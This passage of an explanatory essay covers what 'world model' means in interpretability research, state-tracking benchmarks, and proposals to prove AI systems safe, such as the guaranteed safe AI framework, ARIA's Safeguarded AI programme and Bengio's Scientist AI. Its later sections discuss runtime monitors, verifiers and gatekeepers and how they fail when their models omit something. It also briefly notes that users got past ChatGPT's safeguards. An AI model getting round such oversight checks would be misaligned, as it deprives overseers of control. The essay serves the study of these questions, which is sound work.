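These results are strong evidence that networks can represent the state of a game, but the evidence that they learn its rules is weaker. Since the predicted moves changed correctly with the edited board, the network has learned something close to the rule for which moves are legal. It is less clear whether it has learned the rule for how a move changes the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's activity also encodes which discs the latest move flips. But the network has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't be updating the board one move at a time. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board,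 perhaps by a shortcut that works when few squares are empty. None of these experiments tested whether the network can work out the board that would follow from a move that has not been made, which an agent needs to do in order to plan.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

In Othello the network's record was accurate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a case where results on the usual tests looked equally good but the underlying structure was poor. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides between points in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and some from random routes.

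Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible at the current intersection, and a probe could identify that intersection from the networks' activity more than 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. Two rides at the same intersection with the same destination have the same onward routes open to them, however they got there. The table shows how well the networks' predictions followed this rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many of their routes were valid when random detours replaced some of their turns.

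| Training routes | Same place, same onward routes | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. These maps contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because routes from the correct map, with random errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate drawing.

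The impossible map printed in the paper comes from the network trained on random routes, which handled detours very well. A network can therefore imply an impossible map and still cope with many disruptions. The networks that failed under detours were trained only on efficient routes, which rarely show how to recover from a wrong turn. Popular accounts tend to treat the map and the failure as a single result.

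*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) addresses a similar question about physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict where the planets would go next, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

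The test is somewhat harsh, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so recording the mass would have done little to help the network predict the orbit. But that does not explain why some of the formulas did not include distance, since the network received the positions of both bodies.

Whether this counts as lacking a world model again depends on the definition. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which looks for the cause of the failure, reserves the term for models that capture why things happen as well as what happens next. By that standard, the astronomer Johannes Kepler had no world model of the solar system, although he could predict orbits very accurately. He would have had one in the sense Sutton used for Dyna, except that his model did not include actions.

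### How well do current language models keep track?

The networks in these experiments were small and specialised. In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues also gave large language models seating puzzles. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, solved every puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set.

More recent tests have had mixed results. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, outperform people at tracking characters and objects through natural stories. This is progress on the kind of task that Andreas's beakers were meant to represent.

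Language models still have difficulty tracking state through long, abstract sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by their mathematical structure. In the easiest ones, a state never returns once it has changed, as when a vase breaks. A harder kind includes tracking whether a light is on after its switch has been flipped thousands of times, where missing a single flip makes the answer wrong. Frontier models did well on the easier kinds, but their performance on the harder ones fell to chance once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Results also depended on the task's format, so one failure in one format is weak evidence that a model can't track the state.

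*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well eight models could update an explicit record of a fictional world to reflect the events of a story. Scores fell steadily as the models received less ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking which events caused which.

These results suggest that current models track states well in familiar settings but less reliably when they must apply a rule many times or keep track of what causes what. But the tests measure behaviour, and a correct answer does not show whether the model used a coherent internal representation or shortcuts.

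### Criteria for an internal world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for a world model that deliberately leave out how well a system performs. They point out that a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, but that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game.

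Their basic requirement is that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read a simplified state of the world from the network's activity. They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if an equally simple function can't read the same state directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if an equally simple function can't read the state from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent that distinction, so finding it inside the network is no surprise.
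- It is *causal* if changing it alters some aspect of the output in the expected way.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

The Othello network does well on these criteria. A linear probe can read the board from its activity but not from the activity of a random network, the list of legal moves does not reveal the whole board, and editing the network's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts.

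A well-known result is that language models encode the locations of cities in a form that a linear probe can read. This is weaker evidence of a world model. Simple statistics about which words appear together already contain a rough map, so the models may not have had to learn much to produce one.

The taxi networks show that two reasonable definitions of a world model can differ widely. Vafa, Chen and colleagues require a network to produce all the sequences possible in its world and no others. The table of stored moves would pass this test, but it has no world model by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The taxi networks fail the test, yet a linear probe can usually read the current intersection from their activity. They might also meet the other criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, but nobody has checked.

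The criteria cover only states, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to future work. A network that meets all the criteria might still be unable to predict what a push would do to a box. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called "world models" don't necessarily contain a world model in this sense.

### Must a capable agent have one?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition function. This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, in which the "model" could be a single fixed response.

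The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe completely. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the transition function never changes. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the door, then the window", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices are enough to calculate an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

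|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if a push succeeds with probability 0.8, the agent handles goals of 101 steps, and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true value.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot must push a box 10 times, returning everything to its starting position after each push. It can aim either for more than r successes or for at most r, and its actions reveal which it has chosen. If pushes succeed 80% of the time, the chance of more than 7 successes is 68%, so a perfect robot aims for more than r when r is 7. The chance of more than 8 is only 38%, so it switches to aiming for at most r when r is 8. Anyone who observes the switch can infer that the probability of a successful push is between about 0.74 and 0.84. This range would be narrower with more pushes and wider if the robot were imperfect.

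Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be perfect even though its choices provide no useful bound on the probabilities. If pushing the box is always more likely to move it than waiting, the agent should push whether the probability that a push moves the box is 0.3 or 0.9.

The theorem does not settle whether a given language model has a world model. It requires an agent that observes the complete state, whereas a language model receives text, which describes the world only partly and sometimes falsely. It also applies only to agents that are competent at all the relevant goals, and whether a particular system is that competent has to be tested. In experiments by Richens and colleagues in a toy environment of 20 states, the method still worked fairly well for agents that failed completely at some goals,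 but nobody knows whether that would hold for a chatbot.

Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that someone could recover the transition function from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses such a function when it plans. The Othello experiments do not support the theorem, because they found a representation of states that a network uses, while the theorem concerns rules for how states change, which an agent may never use in that form.

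### "My world model"

Rationalists (an online community interested in reasoning and AI) and amateur and professional forecasters use the term more loosely. A forecaster who says "this election result doesn't fit my world model" means something like "this is not what I expected, given how I think politics works". The term covers everything the speaker believes about a subject, including particular facts, rules of thumb and views about causes. This usage is close to what Minsky meant by "our personal world models", and it involves no claim about how the brain stores these beliefs.

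People who use the term this way may also say that a chatbot "has a good world model". They usually mean that its answers to questions such as "what would happen if this bank failed?" are sensible and consistent with each other. One can judge this by talking to the chatbot, without using a probe or knowing whether the answers come from a coherent representation or from many rules of thumb.

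## What is a world model in proposals to prove an AI system safe?

Some AI safety researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system will not cause serious harm. A proof needs exact premises, so someone has to write down how the system's surroundings respond to what it does. A *verification model* is an explicit mathematical description of those surroundings that people use to prove safety claims.

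Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

1. A **world model** describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
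2. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, for instance that the chance of injuring someone stays below 1 in 10,000.
3. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Without a world model, its owner could prove that it refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. To prove that it never makes anything dangerous, the owner also needs a model that connects sequences to disease.

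Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that found the proof or understand the AI system whose outputs they are checking, but they do have to trust the world model and the specification.

### Proofs about a structure

The approach builds on *model checking*, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France developed independently in the early 1980s. An engineer describes a system as a mathematical structure M, made up of states and the possible moves between them. A program then checks whether M has a property φ, written M ⊨ φ.

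Suppose a robot starts on square 1 of a corridor, with a staircase at square 5. It moves forward one square at a time, and its program stops it on square 4. The property φ is "the robot is never on square 5". In M the robot can reach only squares 1 to 4, so M ⊨ φ.

Now suppose the real floor is sometimes wet, so a move can carry the robot two squares. It can then go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 5 and fall down the stairs. The proof about M is still correct, but the engineer was wrong to treat it as a proof about the corridor.

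A more cautious engineer would let every move in M cover either one square or two, without guessing how likely each is. The checker would then find the route 1, 2, 3, 5 and report it as a counterexample. If the engineer reprograms the robot to stop as soon as it reaches square 3 or 4, the property holds on both wet and dry floors, but the robot stops a square early when the floor is dry.

The word "model" in "model checking" comes from logic, where a model of a sentence is a structure in which the sentence is true. STRIPS used the word for the sentences themselves. To a logician, the formulas ATR(a) and AT(B,b) are a theory with many models, including a room with a red box and a room with a blue one. The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues serves as a model in the logician's sense, a structure about which one proves sentences. It must also serve as a transition function, since it must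 specify what would happen after a given output.

### Six grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have written |
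| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The proof covers every possible world |

Dreamer's learned dynamics model and Genie 4 would be at Level 1. These networks may predict well, but nobody can read their assumptions and dispute them.

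The top level suits claims that don't depend on the outside world, such as "this program always returns a sorted list". It is useless for most claims about harm to people, because almost any action would hurt someone in some imaginable world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with stricter models for sensors than for social behaviour.

### How much does a proof guarantee?

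Suppose a proof shows that a system has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, provided that its world model is adequate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters, and that nothing limits the risk if it does. Then

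P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010099

The overall guarantee is an upper bound on risk of about 1.01%, a hundred times weaker than the figure in the proof. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would only lower the total to 1.00%, while halving the chance of an inadequate model would lower it to about 0.51%.

This figure is an upper bound on the risk. If only one in a hundred inadequate models led to harm, the risk would be about 0.02%, but someone would have to justify the one-in-a-hundred estimate separately.

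A 1% chance of a serious omission is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the errors in a risk estimate into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Computer-checked proofs nearly eliminate errors of calculation, but not errors of theory or modelling.

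Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000 steps. That is a good reason to prove safety over short periods and then check again, but the formula doesn't give the value of ε.

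### Can a model cover biology and people?

The main objection is that nobody can make a model accurate enough for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers can offer only estimates for physical systems. Engineers used formal verification to rule out failures from bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

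Biology is much harder to model. Dickson believes that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the whole body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

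Society may be even harder to model. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation would require a model of everyone who might read it and what they might do with it. Worden likewise argues that a world model for safety must include people's social and mental lives, because AI does harm there as well as in the physical world.

Part of this criticism targets a stronger claim than the 2024 paper makes. Dickson describes the goal as a failure rate of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme in this field, replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. But this does not help with the accuracy of the model.

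Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives three replies to that problem in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

A conservative model can be inexact as long as everything it implies is true. It might establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, just as the cautious model of the corridor allowed for the robot slipping without predicting when it would. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in the virus could get it into a human cell, and refusing to make the sequence if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

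Her suggestion is a reasonable answer to the demand for a simulated body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which doesn't depend on a virus's ability to enter cells. Ammann accepts that her full plan is beyond current capabilities.

An overly cautious model can also make proof impossible. If the model allows for pedestrians stepping in front of a car at any moment, nobody can prove that a moving car will never hit one. The engineer has to assume something about how pedestrians behave, and the proof is only as reliable as that assumption.

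Ammann thinks the approach suits areas scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for chatbots. In a comment on her article, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the work is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. This seems fair, since a proof about a grid controller doesn't restrain a general-purpose agent elsewhere. Ammann's best answer is that secure infrastructure would limit the damage such an agent could do.

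A **runtime monitor** compares observations with the model's predictions while the system operates, and hands control to a simpler backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is useful when the guarantee depends on a model, because it checks whether the model still holds. But it helps only if the discrepancy shows up in time, which it would not if the robot slipped for the first time at the top of the stairs.

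Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, harmful plans must be able to predict the world well. This does not show that people could inspect such a model. The AI's predictions might come from a structure inside a neural network that nobody can read, and a probe finds only the facts that researchers train it to look for. A safety proof also has to cover every plan the system might try, not just the one working plan that an attacker needs.

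### What has happened to the idea in practice?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

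The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the project because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, though existing projects continued. Ammann then took over as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

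ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now has cybersecurity as its first target. According to its web page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a program's surroundings consist largely of other code with exact rules. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Even in cybersecurity, the model can omit something. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A commenter on Dickson's article points out that proving a program resists attack is much easier than proving it will never trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere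 on the internet. The second proof would need a model of that server.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has a different plan for obtaining a world model. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. Its world model is a neural network that generates theories and gives each theory T a weight in light of the data D:

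P(T|D) ∝ P(D|T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

Theories get more weight if they fit the data well and are short. A second network, the inference machine, answers questions by approximating the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

Suppose a robot is about to push a box near a staircase. One theory implies that the box will stop safely, and another gives a 90% chance that it will fall on someone. Both fit the data equally well, but the second takes three more bits to state, so it gets an eighth of the weight. If these are the only theories, their weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the estimated chance of harm is 0.9 × 1/9 = 10%. An ordinary network might settle on the first theory and predict no danger. A Scientist AI that serves as a safety check on another system, with a 1% limit on the chance of harm, would block the push.

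Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much simpler than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. The world model can also generate artificial examples for training the inference machine, so the whole system should need less real data.

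In this design, as in Dreamer, a network learns the model from data. Dreamer's latent states are lists of numbers, but the theories in this design are statements about causes and effects, written in ordinary or formal language, that an expert could read and dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues place the approach at Level 2, or Level 4 if the theories pass further checks.

An expert could still read only a small sample of the theories. The answers come from the inference machine, a neural network that may not average the theories correctly. Even in a readable theory, a word such as "harm" may not mean what people mean by it.

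*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the design. Its main component is a Predictor that gives probabilities for statements about the world. An Explainer can propose intermediate statements to improve the Predictor's answers, as a proof sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a theorem. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. But it measures the probability of harm by the ideal conclusions from the available data, not by what would happen in the real world. If the data give too little reason to suspect that the floor is wet, the robot could still slide down the stairs even though the Predictor satisfies the theorem.
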